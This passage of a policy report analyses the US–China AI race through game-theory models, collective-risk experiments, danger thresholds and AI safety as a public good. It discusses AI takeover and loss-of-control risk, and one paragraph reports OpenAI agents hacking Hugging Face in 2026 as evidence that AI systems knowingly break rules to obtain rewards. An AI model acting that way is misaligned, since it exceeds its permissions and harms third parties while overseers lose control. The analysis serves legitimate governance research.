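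- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1.
- The cost of catastrophe, C, falls on both states and can exceed 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how sharply a lead in capability turns into a victory.

A state that pauses takes no risk, and one that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. The four quantities determine which of four "worlds" the states end up in.

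| World | Stable outcome | What the states want |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe would cost so much that racing offers neither state a worthwhile gain |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each would pause if it were sure that the other would |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | The frontrunner can afford caution, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
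| Preemption | Both race | Each fears its rival's victory more than the risk of catastrophe |

Safe Harmony and Preemption match the earlier model's results. Trust and Subversion appear because Roussel and colleagues allowed a catastrophe to be worse than defeat and replaced a sliding scale of safety with a choice between two policies.

What separates the worlds is the value of C at which each state changes its mind. If both states follow the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a pausing rival gives a state a boost, B, equal to 0.15/σ. Let L be the chance that a state would lose if both followed the same policy. It then prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

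C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × L − 1,

and to pause even though its rival is racing when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × L − 1.

Both thresholds are higher for the laggard, which is more likely to lose. For equal rivals L is 0.5, and the formulas give these values:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | C at which a state pauses if its rival does | C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
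|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, equal rivals face Preemption when C is below 1.6, Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is higher. The Trust range is much wider than in the worked example because only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. A state that pauses while its rival races wins just 18% of the time, and it prevents a catastrophe only when it wins. C must therefore be very high before pausing alone is worthwhile.

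A gap between the states changes this. If Δ is 0.2 in the top row, the frontrunner would win 88% of contests in which both followed the same policy. Once C reaches about 1.4, the frontrunner pauses regardless of what the laggard does, but the laggard keeps racing until C is about 3.6. Between those values, the states are in the world of Subversion. By the same formulas, Trust can occur only if the states are close, with Δ no greater than about 0.13.

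These results are a reason to take restraint seriously, but they don't show that the real thresholds are near these values. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but in their formulas one state always wins, so σ behaves more like luck in the contest.

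The model's results depend mostly on the 15% figure. It comes from surveys in which AI researchers estimated the danger from advanced AI in general, but the model uses it as the extra danger of racing compared with pausing. Changing it has mixed effects, because the same number also sets how much speed a state gains by racing. With a 5% risk, equal rivals in the top row would pause together from C = 2.9 instead of 1.6, but each would pause alone from 5.2 instead of 8.9. The model also leaves out the possibility of pausing now and racing later, because each state chooses only once between the two policies. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would narrow the conditions for a pause.

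### Another way to reach a trust game

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) builds its argument on the assumptions of those who support a race, without estimating the risk. Supporters assume that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, the paper argues, an ASI that escaped control could defeat any army, including its owner's. A decisive lead would also require very fast progress, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and that would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. A race therefore becomes more dangerous as the case for it gets stronger. The paper adds that rivals might attack to stop an ASI project, and that the project's controllers could seize power at home.

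They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for the trust game. In their illustrative payoffs, if read to match that definition, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state with those payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, which supports their claim that verification need not be close to perfect.

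Another of the paper's examples supports the opposite conclusion. The United States is about to develop ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back. It regards a Chinese victory as no better than a loss of control, so it races. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. The rivalry is of the same kind in both examples, but holding back requires very different amounts of trust, and the political argument is largely about which example is closer to the truth.

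The 90% example also shows that Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma does not depend on extinction being worse than conquest. They assume that governments care above all about survival and treat both as the worst possible outcome, which means C = 0 in the worked example. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, because victory is worth twice as much as a mutual pause. But a state that wants only security might value the pause at 0.9 instead of 0.5. Racing against a pausing rival would bring it at most 0.85, which is less than the pause is worth, so the game is a trust game even when C is zero.

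States can therefore end up in a trust game either because they dread catastrophe much more than defeat, or because victory would give them little that they don't already have in peace. The second reason cannot apply to a government that seeks dominance. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced it is pursuing "global AI dominance".

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, also find that cooperation depends on how the benefits of being first compare with the risks. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) concludes that two countries will tend to accelerate development when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*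 (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a similar race could create conditions for cooperation.

### Who believes the risk is large?

Researchers disagree about the danger. According to Roussel and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of disasters as bad as extinction or a permanent loss of human control, while median estimates of extinction are often about 5%. In the worked example, lowering the estimate from 15% to 5% raises the first boundary from 2.33 to 9. Two governments that both accepted the survey's results could therefore still disagree about which game they were playing.

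The LessWrong post reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind say only that it is not zero. By the post's calculation, a 10% risk is enough to turn the race into a trust game if doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, both compared with a world where nobody builds ASI.

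Many members of the public are worried too. In a 2023 YouGov poll cited by Roussel and colleagues, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. The LessWrong post gives more recent figures, which its author had an AI agent look up. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll of October 2025, 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity someday, and in a Pew survey of February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. The questions differed, so these polls cannot show a trend, and they do not measure how much respondents would give up to reduce the risk.

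Officials' views matter most, but the evidence about them is the weakest. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognize how much harm a disaster would do, citing the declaration on frontier AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. Those steps show that governments had noticed the risk. But they demanded little, and a state can fund a safety institute while racing as hard as it can.

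Under President Trump, the United States has given more weight to the prize for reaching ASI first. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and write that his administration has shown little concern for whether an ASI would pursue the goals its makers intended. Yet the administration has allowed Nvidia, the American chip designer, to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the first ASI would decide everything would be unlikely to do that. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to reach ASI first, though they warn that American talk of a race could push it to try. President Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, according to the LessWrong post, whose author was unsure what to make of it. Neither government clearly behaves as if it expects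 a decisive victory or a shared catastrophe soon.

### If AI is a "normal" technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether such a catastrophe is a sensible basis for policy. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, according to a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025). They expect it to have large effects but object to both hopeful and fearful visions that treat it like a separate species. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also from the center, describes a later essay by the two. In it, they set out the downsides of extraordinary measures against new technology, which by almost any standard would include an international moratorium, and urge governments to improve ordinary policymaking.

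Their critics dispute the view of AI behind this advice. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly through society, that its progress faces strict speed limits, and that people can manage the risks by controlling AI systems without also giving them the right goals. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, concedes that they may be more right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but argues that some of their predictions about AI forecasting and persuasion have already proved wrong or soon will.

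In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to obtain the rewards they were trained to seek. The incident counts against the idea that developers already have their systems under control, but it did far less damage than C represents.

If AI is a "normal" technology, both the catastrophe and the prize in the race models are smaller. If AI spreads slowly and rivals can copy it, the winner's advantage is small, and a state has less reason to take risks to be first. By the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals with σ at 0.1 can sustain a mutual pause even at C = 0 if W is below about 0.39. So if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI, a dangerous race need not be more likely. But their view would remove the reason for thinking that AI cooperation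 differs in kind from trade cooperation, since governments would mostly be dealing with ordinary commercial competition and misuse.

### States that gamble, and leaders who discount

The argument that a shared disaster gives states reason to cooperate is least reliable for a state that expects to lose the race. Such a state gains little from a safe race that its rival wins, so it may prefer a small chance of winning even if that risks catastrophe. This happens in the world of Subversion, where the frontrunner's caution makes the gamble more attractive because pausing slows the frontrunner down.

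A government may also consider defeat about as bad as catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. For such officials, C is close to zero. If one government puts C at 5 and its rival puts it at 1, the worked example predicts that the first will pause whatever happens and the rival will race.

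Delay has a similar effect. Suppose a government puts C at 5, expects any catastrophe to come ten years after the benefits of winning, and has a yearly discount factor of 0.9. The catastrophe then counts for 5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.7, in today's decision. That is below 2.33, so the government races. Patience therefore helps here by making a state care more about the harm it might do to itself, whereas in trade it helps by making a state care more about its partners' retaliation.

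Leaders may give less weight to the long term than their countries' interests require. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration faces a presidential election every four years and may choose policies that help it stay in power over those that serve the country in the long run. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that a leader who expects ASI to defeat ageing might see a fast race as a chance to live more or less forever instead of dying, which would make winning enormously valuable to that leader personally. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers are more likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That might make them less inclined to attack a rival's AI programme, but it would also lead them to underestimate the danger in their own.

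### Degree or kind?

C can rise gradually, and the payoffs do not jump when it passes 2.33. Racing against a pausing rival brings a state a tiny gain just below that value and a tiny loss just above it. The difference is still one of kind by this report's definition, because what states want from each other has changed. A larger C changes one payoff relative to the others instead of scaling them all equally, and above 2.33 their order is reversed.

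The way to hold an agreement together also changes. Below 2.33, two states that want a pause need some way to punish cheating. Between 2.33 and 2.83, each needs only to be convinced that the other will pause, so inspection can sustain the agreement as retaliation does in trade. Above 2.83, each would pause without being asked, which is closer to what Keohane called harmony than to cooperation. Even the most powerful states would then prefer restraint that others did not return, whereas in trade such restraint mainly suits small countries.

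This difference depends on the situation, not on AI as such. An accident or an election could move a government from one game to another even if the technology stayed the same. Better safety research could even make an agreement harder to keep. If it cut each racer's risk from 15% to 5%, a state that put C at 5 would switch from pausing to racing, whatever its rival did. Governments also cannot observe C or the exact risk, so they would not know how close they were to a boundary between games. Experiments suggest that this sort of uncertainty can itself weaken cooperation.

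The argument also covers only some of the risks that states might discuss. It applies to a loss of control over AI, but states would still have to deter AI attacks on their infrastructure in the ordinary way.

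## Whether a known danger point makes cooperation easier

Governments deciding whether to slow down on AI don't know how bad a catastrophe would be, or how far they can go before they risk one. In laboratory experiments, these two kinds of uncertainty have very different effects. People usually avoid disaster when they know where it begins, but when they know only roughly, many leave the effort to others, even though the disaster would be just as bad.

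Researchers designed most of these experiments with climate change in mind. Players give up money to prevent a loss that would affect the whole group. States that held back on AI would give up speed instead, but each would still make its own sacrifice while everyone shared the protection.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it. The risk was 90% in ten groups, 50% in another ten and 10% in the last ten, and the players knew it from the start.

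Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one did at 50%, and none did at 10%. The failures at 10% are no surprise, because a player who paid a fair share of the target, €20, was left with €20. If nobody paid, a player would keep an average of €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%, so paying was clearly worthwhile only in the 90% groups.

Those groups were playing a six-player trust game, yet half of them missed the target. Six people can reach €120 in many ways, and anyone who pays less than €20 keeps more if somebody else makes up the difference. The players therefore faced a bargaining problem like the one Fearon described, which they had to solve without talking.

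### When the threshold is uncertain

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied how precisely players in a game knew the amount they needed to contribute. They reported results for 500 students, with ten groups of ten playing each of five versions of the game.

Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. In one version the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, a computer drew it from a range centred on 150 after the players had bought their chips. Before buying, players proposed a group total and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

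| Threshold (chips) | Expected loss avoided by one more chip | Average group total | Players who kept their pledge | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 for the chip that reaches the threshold | 150.9 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 153.5 | 80% | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had a 30–80% chance |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 117.4 | 55% | None |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 112.9 | 46% | None |
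| 100–200 | €0.15 | 77.2 | 18% | None for certain; one had a 7% chance |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, as the theory predicted. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95, after the €0.05 that comes back. When the range is ten chips wide, each chip within it cuts the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth a tenth of €15, or €1.50. When the range is 20 chips wide, each chip cuts the chance by 5 percentage points, which is worth only €0.75. A chip is therefore worth buying only when the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

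Suppose ten players facing the 140–160 range agree to buy 16 chips each. That rules out disaster and leaves each with €12. A player who then skips the six expensive chips saves €5.70 but raises the chance of disaster to 30%, at an expected cost of €4.50, so cheating gains that player €1.20 on average. But if all ten cheat this way, the group buys only 100 chips, disaster is certain, and each ends up with nothing. The players therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, like the tariff problem.

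If the players know that the threshold is 150 and agree to buy 15 chips each, a player who skips the five expensive chips saves €4.75 but brings on the full €15 loss. Nobody gains by cheating on the others, so this is a trust game.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss need not have this effect. If the threshold is 150 but the loss could be either €10 or €20, skipping the expensive chips still saves €4.75 and costs at least €10, so the player's best choice is the same. In Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier experiments, players still cooperated under this kind of uncertainty. The uncertainty would matter if the expected loss were close to the cost of preventing it. In the race example in the last section, two governments could therefore disagree widely about how much damage a catastrophe would do and still both want to pause, provided both estimates were well above the boundary.

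A shared catastrophe frees states from the kind of dilemma they face in trade only if they know fairly well where the danger lies. If they do, Barrett and Dannenberg argue, fear of crossing the threshold enforces cooperation. If they don't, they need another means of enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) found in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking a shared problem to trade creates, at best, another coordination game.

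### Repeated games and late warnings

Players in the chip game chose only once, but governments can watch one another and adjust. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) therefore returned to ten rounds and groups of six, and let players make pledges before the first and sixth rounds. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster on average. Groups told only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance. Uncertainty still lowered the chance of avoiding disaster, but less than in the chip game, where the widest range brought it to almost zero.

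Other groups began with the same wide range but received a warning halfway through that narrowed it. Narrowing it to $84–$156 did not help. Narrowing it to $108–$132 raised the average chance of success to 61%, but with only ten groups in each version, the improvement over 42% was not statistically significant. Even then, only two of the ten groups paid the $22 per player that would have removed all risk.

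A larger experiment qualifies the earlier results by showing that cooperation also depends on how much a group has to give up. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 25 groups in each version. All the groups reached a known threshold of 100 tokens, which took half of the players' money, but only 64% reached a known threshold of 150, which took three-quarters of it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, 28% of groups contributed 150 tokens. But when it could be anywhere from 50 to 150, players contributed no less than those who knew it was 100.

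Some groups in that experiment learned halfway through that the threshold was about 150 tokens, not 100. They contributed much more in the later rounds, but no more than 36% of them reached 150. States that discovered late that dangerous AI was closer than they had thought might greatly increase their efforts and still do too little.

Communication helps, but it has limits. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that it improved results even in culturally mixed groups, but did not change the behaviour of committed free riders. Differences in wealth add a dispute over who should pay. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% version of the original game, along with a version in which players started with between €20 and €60, and found that the effort was unfairly divided. Hurlstone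 and colleagues describe another experiment in which pledges made success much more likely, because rich players could signal that they would cover what poorer players could not afford.

### From students to governments

The players in these games were mostly students playing for small sums, and they spent their own money. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided 18 players into six "countries" of three. This is a little closer to international politics, but players in such games still don't have to answer to voters, an army or an industry.

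The small sums may make the results too pessimistic for AI. In the chip game, the dividing line is the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip. If the loss had been €150 instead of €15, the line would have been about 158 chips, and cooperation could have been stable even if the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. The threat of a catastrophe as bad as extinction might therefore sustain cooperation even when governments are very unsure where the danger begins. That is only a prediction of the model, and it depends on governments taking the loss seriously.

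The absence of rivalry has the opposite effect. Disaster cost every player in the chip game the same amount, and nobody won a prize for finishing ahead. If a player valued each euro of lead over the others as much as a euro of their own, an expensive chip would in effect cost €1.95, and the dividing line would fall from 15.8 chips to 7.7. Even the 145–155 version would then become a prisoner's dilemma.

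The US–China case would also involve two main players instead of the five, six or ten in the experiments. The number of players does not affect the dividing line in Barrett and Dannenberg's model, though two governments might find it easier to watch each other. But the governments would know less than the participants in the experiments, who all had the same information about the threshold and eventually saw what others in their group had paid. Governments make their own private estimates of the danger and can conceal how far their developers have got.

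### Where to draw a line for AI

There is no agreed point at which AI becomes dangerous, but governments are closer to agreeing on which dangers to worry about. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists four that recur in national policies: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems their operators cannot control. Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI says in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. In the terms of the experiments, this is more like agreeing that a loss is possible than knowing the threshold.

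Qi Haotian (2025) of Peking University also thinks it matters how clearly states can identify a risk. He sorts international AI relations into four types, from joint development to confrontation, according to how high the risks are and how easy they are to identify. He argues that technical faults tend to be easy to identify, while complex interactions and slow, indirect effects are not. He adds that states which perceive the level of risk differently will also differ in their willingness to cooperate. The risk of loss of control seems hard to identify, at least until a system has shown some sign of it.

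Lawmakers have often used computing power as a substitute for a known danger point, counting the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a system. GCSP reports that South Korea's rules use roughly 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point, alongside capability and social impact. A Chinese standards framework has a special tier for systems near the same level, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress proposes a comparable threshold. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, proposes an international band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, combined with evidence that a system is well beyond earlier ones.

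Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and inspectors could in principle check the estimate against the chips and electricity used. But training compute is a poor guide to what the finished system can do, and as training methods improve, developers can build more capable systems without crossing a fixed threshold. The think tank therefore wants governments to review its band as algorithms improve.

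A threshold based on tested capabilities would match the danger more closely. For example, a government could require extra safeguards once a system could help a novice make a biological weapon. GCSP reports that a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia requires tests for extreme risks before release, and that one from G42, an Emirati company, increases scrutiny as capabilities cross set levels. A US executive order of June 2026 set up plans for a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release.

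Capability tests also have weaknesses. A developer must build a system before anyone can test it, a test can miss an ability, and a rival government has to trust results that it may not be able to reproduce. Compute is therefore easier for states to verify, but capability tests give them more information about the risk. States could combine the two by using compute to decide which systems to test and test results to decide what to do about those systems.

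Neither kind of line would deter a state as the known threshold did in the laboratory. A group that fell short of 150 chips lost its money at once, whereas a developer suffers no harm merely from training a system with slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP. States can use an agreed line to know what to expect of one another, but they would still have to enforce it themselves unless it happens to lie close to a real danger. In climate research, *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) makes the related argument that tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to prompt action or serve as policy goals.

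Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Chinese think tank, argues that no single danger line for AI can stay valid. He proposes graded levels of risk, each with its own level of response. China has already updated its own classification of risks in the third version of its AI safety framework, released in September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

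Some experimental evidence supports intermediate steps. In a ten-round game that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, groups that also had to reach a target by the halfway point were modestly more likely to reach the final one. Graded levels would also let two governments start with easy measures, such as sharing warnings, before either had to give up much. But the players in that game knew both targets exactly. States would have to agree on the boundary of every level and on which systems belonged in it, and a government that wanted to continue development could always argue that its newest system belonged one level lower.

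## AI safety as a public good, and the risk to shared infrastructure

Even if two governments agreed on where the danger began, they would need a way to respond if one of them crossed that line. In the olives dispute, WTO members let the EU raise tariffs against the United States alone. A government can't withhold a lower risk of AI catastrophe from one rival in the same way, because safety work that makes a worldwide disaster less likely also protects the rival, whether or not it has contributed.

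Economists call a benefit of this sort a public good. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives the two conditions. The benefit is non-excludable, so if any country has it, people in every country have it. It is also non-rival, so one country's use leaves no less for the others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives examples that show why both conditions matter. A satellite network can serve one more user without leaving less for the others, but its owner can refuse to serve a country. It is hard to keep countries from fishing in the ocean, but each fleet's catch leaves fewer fish for the rest. A stable climate meets both conditions, and so does a low risk of world war. Market access is excludable, which is why trading states can use it as a reward or a penalty.

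### Retaliation that hurts the state using it

Suppose two states each take a precaution that costs 2 a year, and each precaution lowers the yearly chance of a shared AI disaster by one percentage point. If a disaster would cost each state 300, each precaution is worth 3 a year to each state. If one state drops its precaution and the other retaliates by dropping its own, the second state saves 2 but loses another 3, so it is worse off than if it had not retaliated. The first state can work this out, so it will not believe a threat to retaliate.

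The answer changes if each state would lose only 150 in a disaster. Each precaution is then worth 1.5 to the state that takes it, which is less than it costs. A state that stops in reply to a breach gains 0.5 compared with carrying on alone, and its rival loses 1.5. The threat to stop is therefore credible, and reciprocity can sustain the precautions as it sustains low tariffs. Retaliation leaves a state worse off only when the precaution it drops is worth more to it than it costs, and if both states believed their precautions were worth that much, they would have little reason to cheat.

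The difficult case is when the two states disagree about how bad a disaster would be. If the careful state puts the loss at 300 and its rival puts it at 150, the rival gains 0.5 by dropping its precaution, and it knows the careful state will keep its own. The more a government fears the disaster, the less able it is to deter a less worried rival by threatening to drop its own precaution too.

Retaliation in safety has another fault when more than two states are involved. A government that relaxed its precautions to punish one careless rival would raise the risk for every state that had kept its commitments.

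### Withholding something else

A careful state could still threaten to withhold chips, AI models or access to its market. The rival in the example gains only 0.5 a year by cheating, so any trade penalty larger than that would be enough. The Montreal Protocol on ozone restricted trade with non-members, and Anomaly reports Barrett's view that this solved the treaty's free-rider problem. Safety remains a public good under such a scheme, but states enforce it through markets, from which they can exclude one another.

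This reply is sound in principle and narrows the gap between AI and trade, but it is weaker when applied to the United States and China. A penalty deters only if the target expects to avoid it by behaving well. Washington already restricts China's purchases of advanced Nvidia chips on national security grounds, so it cannot threaten to introduce those restrictions as a penalty. It could offer to relax them in return for safety measures, but that would be an exchange of concessions much like a trade deal.

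China can also retaliate. After the Pentagon added Alibaba, BYD and other firms to a list of companies it said supported the Chinese military, Beijing placed export controls on two American rare-earth companies, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. A penalty for unsafe AI would add to this dispute, and Beijing might well see it as another attempt to hold back Chinese industry.

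Withholding a product also encourages others to offer substitutes. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*, reported that by the end of that month Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing had launched models that they presented as alternatives. The launches do not prove that the substitutes are as good, but a threat to withhold models weakens as substitutes improve.

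Proportionality is also a problem, because nobody could confidently calculate how many dollars of chip sales are equivalent to a small rise in the chance of catastrophe.

### Five ways to supply a public good

Barrett divides global public goods into five types according to whose effort determines how much of the good everyone gets. The research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduces his scheme and applies it to AI. The table adds an AI task that fits each type and a case in which one state makes an effort of 3 and another an effort of 8.

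| Type | What determines the result | Efforts of 3 and 8 | AI safety task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The largest effort | 8 | Published safety research |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | 3 | Securing model weights |
| Aggregate effort | The total | 11 | Finding and fixing flaws in shared software |
| Mutual restraint | Whether every state refrains | No sum applies, as one breach can undo the result | Not building a dangerous system |
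| Coordination | Whether states do the same thing | No sum applies, as what counts is whether they match | Shared test standards |

If researchers in one country find a reliable way to control powerful AI and publish it, a second discovery of the same method adds nothing. Barrett thinks that such "single best effort" goods do not normally need difficult enforcement, because at least one state usually gains enough to fund the whole effort. Anomaly cautions that states still supply too little of them, since each would prefer another capable country to pay. AI Impacts expected governments to make a substantial attempt at the technical problems of controlling superintelligence, provided they were not racing. But a published method protects nobody until developers use it, and if one careless developer can cause a disaster, adoption is a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends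 on the least careful developer.

Securing model weights has that structure from the start. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. If two countries have equally dangerous models, the thief will try the one that is easier to steal. Barrett puts securing nuclear materials in the same class. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese specialists, Kyle Chan describes a similar problem with safeguards on models already on sale. If American and Chinese rules differ, criminals and terrorists will use whichever country's systems refuse the fewest of their requests, which he calls "safety arbitrage".

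In weakest-link problems, helping a rival can work better than punishing it. In the table's example, the stronger state gains nothing by raising its own effort from 8 to 9, but both states are safer if it helps the weaker one go from 3 to 4. For AI, this could mean American experts helping Chinese laboratories guard their models, which most officials in Washington would find hard to defend. But DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish weights for anyone to download, and once an open model has a dangerous ability, guarding the same ability elsewhere achieves little. Their models have typically been behind the best American ones, so the strongest closed models are still worth guarding.

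Refraining from building a dangerous system is mutual restraint, the type the race models apply to. It costs no money, but Barrett considers it hard to enforce. With AI, the state that breaks its promise may also win the race, and the public-good argument doesn't make winning any less valuable.

Shared test standards are easier. Once enough countries use the same test for, say, whether a model can help make a biological weapon, the rest have good reason to adopt it, though countries may first disagree over whose test to use. Blomquist and colleagues instead classify developing safety assessment standards as an aggregate-effort problem, because developers might move to countries with lighter rules. The disagreement disappears if agreeing on a test and making developers pass it are separate tasks, because only agreeing on the test is a coordination problem.

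These tasks vary so much that one treaty is unlikely to suit them all. Similarly, De Neufville and Baum (2021) find in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* that regulation, markets and self-organised communities can each help, but that none is likely to solve every problem.

### Where the public-good label stops fitting

In a study published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in March 2025, Blomquist and colleagues from American, Chinese, European and other institutions accept that AI safety, as an outcome, is a public good. Safety measures tend to protect people outside the country that adopts them, and much of the knowledge behind them spreads through open publication. They also accept that, as is usual with public goods, companies and states invest too little because they pay the full cost and receive only part of the benefit.

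They add that a powerful state may gain so much from safety that it provides some whatever others do. Both states are in this position in the first version of the example above, where a disaster means a loss of 300. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately could still provoke each other into racing.

Their main reservation is that the resources needed to produce safety are limited, and those who have them can keep them from others. These resources include computing power, research money and skilled people. Governance expertise is also scarce in many countries. A state can therefore benefit from safety without being able to obtain the resources to produce it.

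Sharing safety tools is hard because some of them also make AI more capable, a problem that Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". For example, better ways of seeing how a model works could help its developer both supervise it and build a stronger one. Blomquist and colleagues think states could share shutdown mechanisms, incident procedures and tools for detecting harmful content fairly easily. Research on reliability and on giving AI systems the right goals is harder to separate from research on making them more powerful. A government that worries more about a rival's capabilities than about accidents would hesitate to share it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure as ways around this.

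Calling AI safety a public good may also make it easier for the few companies and countries that create most of the danger to do less, because safety becomes everyone's task. Poorer countries may fear that safety rules will slow their development, as many did in climate talks. A company that has to give away its safety research may do less of it. Blomquist and colleagues would therefore build on national and regional rules, where it is clearer who must act.

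In his review, Anomaly criticises Barrett for stretching the term "public good" to cover human rights and a ban on therapeutic cloning. He argues that an outcome should count only if people actually want it, and that being desirable under some moral theory is not enough. Preventing human extinction easily meets this test, but "AI safety" covers much more. According to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Chinese developers spend most of their compliance effort on controlling political and social content. That does not protect people abroad. Two governments could therefore both promise safe AI but share only a small part of what they mean by it.

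### Flaws in software that everyone uses

Protecting infrastructure fits the label "public good" less well. A loss of control over AI might harm every country at once, whereas an attack on a power grid or a hospital starts in one place and reaches other countries only through systems they share. Software spreads harm furthest, because companies and ministries around the world run the same operating systems, browsers and free code libraries. Payments connect banks, so a bank that stops paying leaves others abroad short of money. Harm can also spread through the internal networks that link multinational companies' offices.

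The NotPetya attack of June 2017 spread by all but the second of these routes. It began in accounting software used by Ukrainian businesses, then disabled computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, but the attack also reached Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft.

AI now finds software flaws much faster than people do. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company kept the model from the public but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

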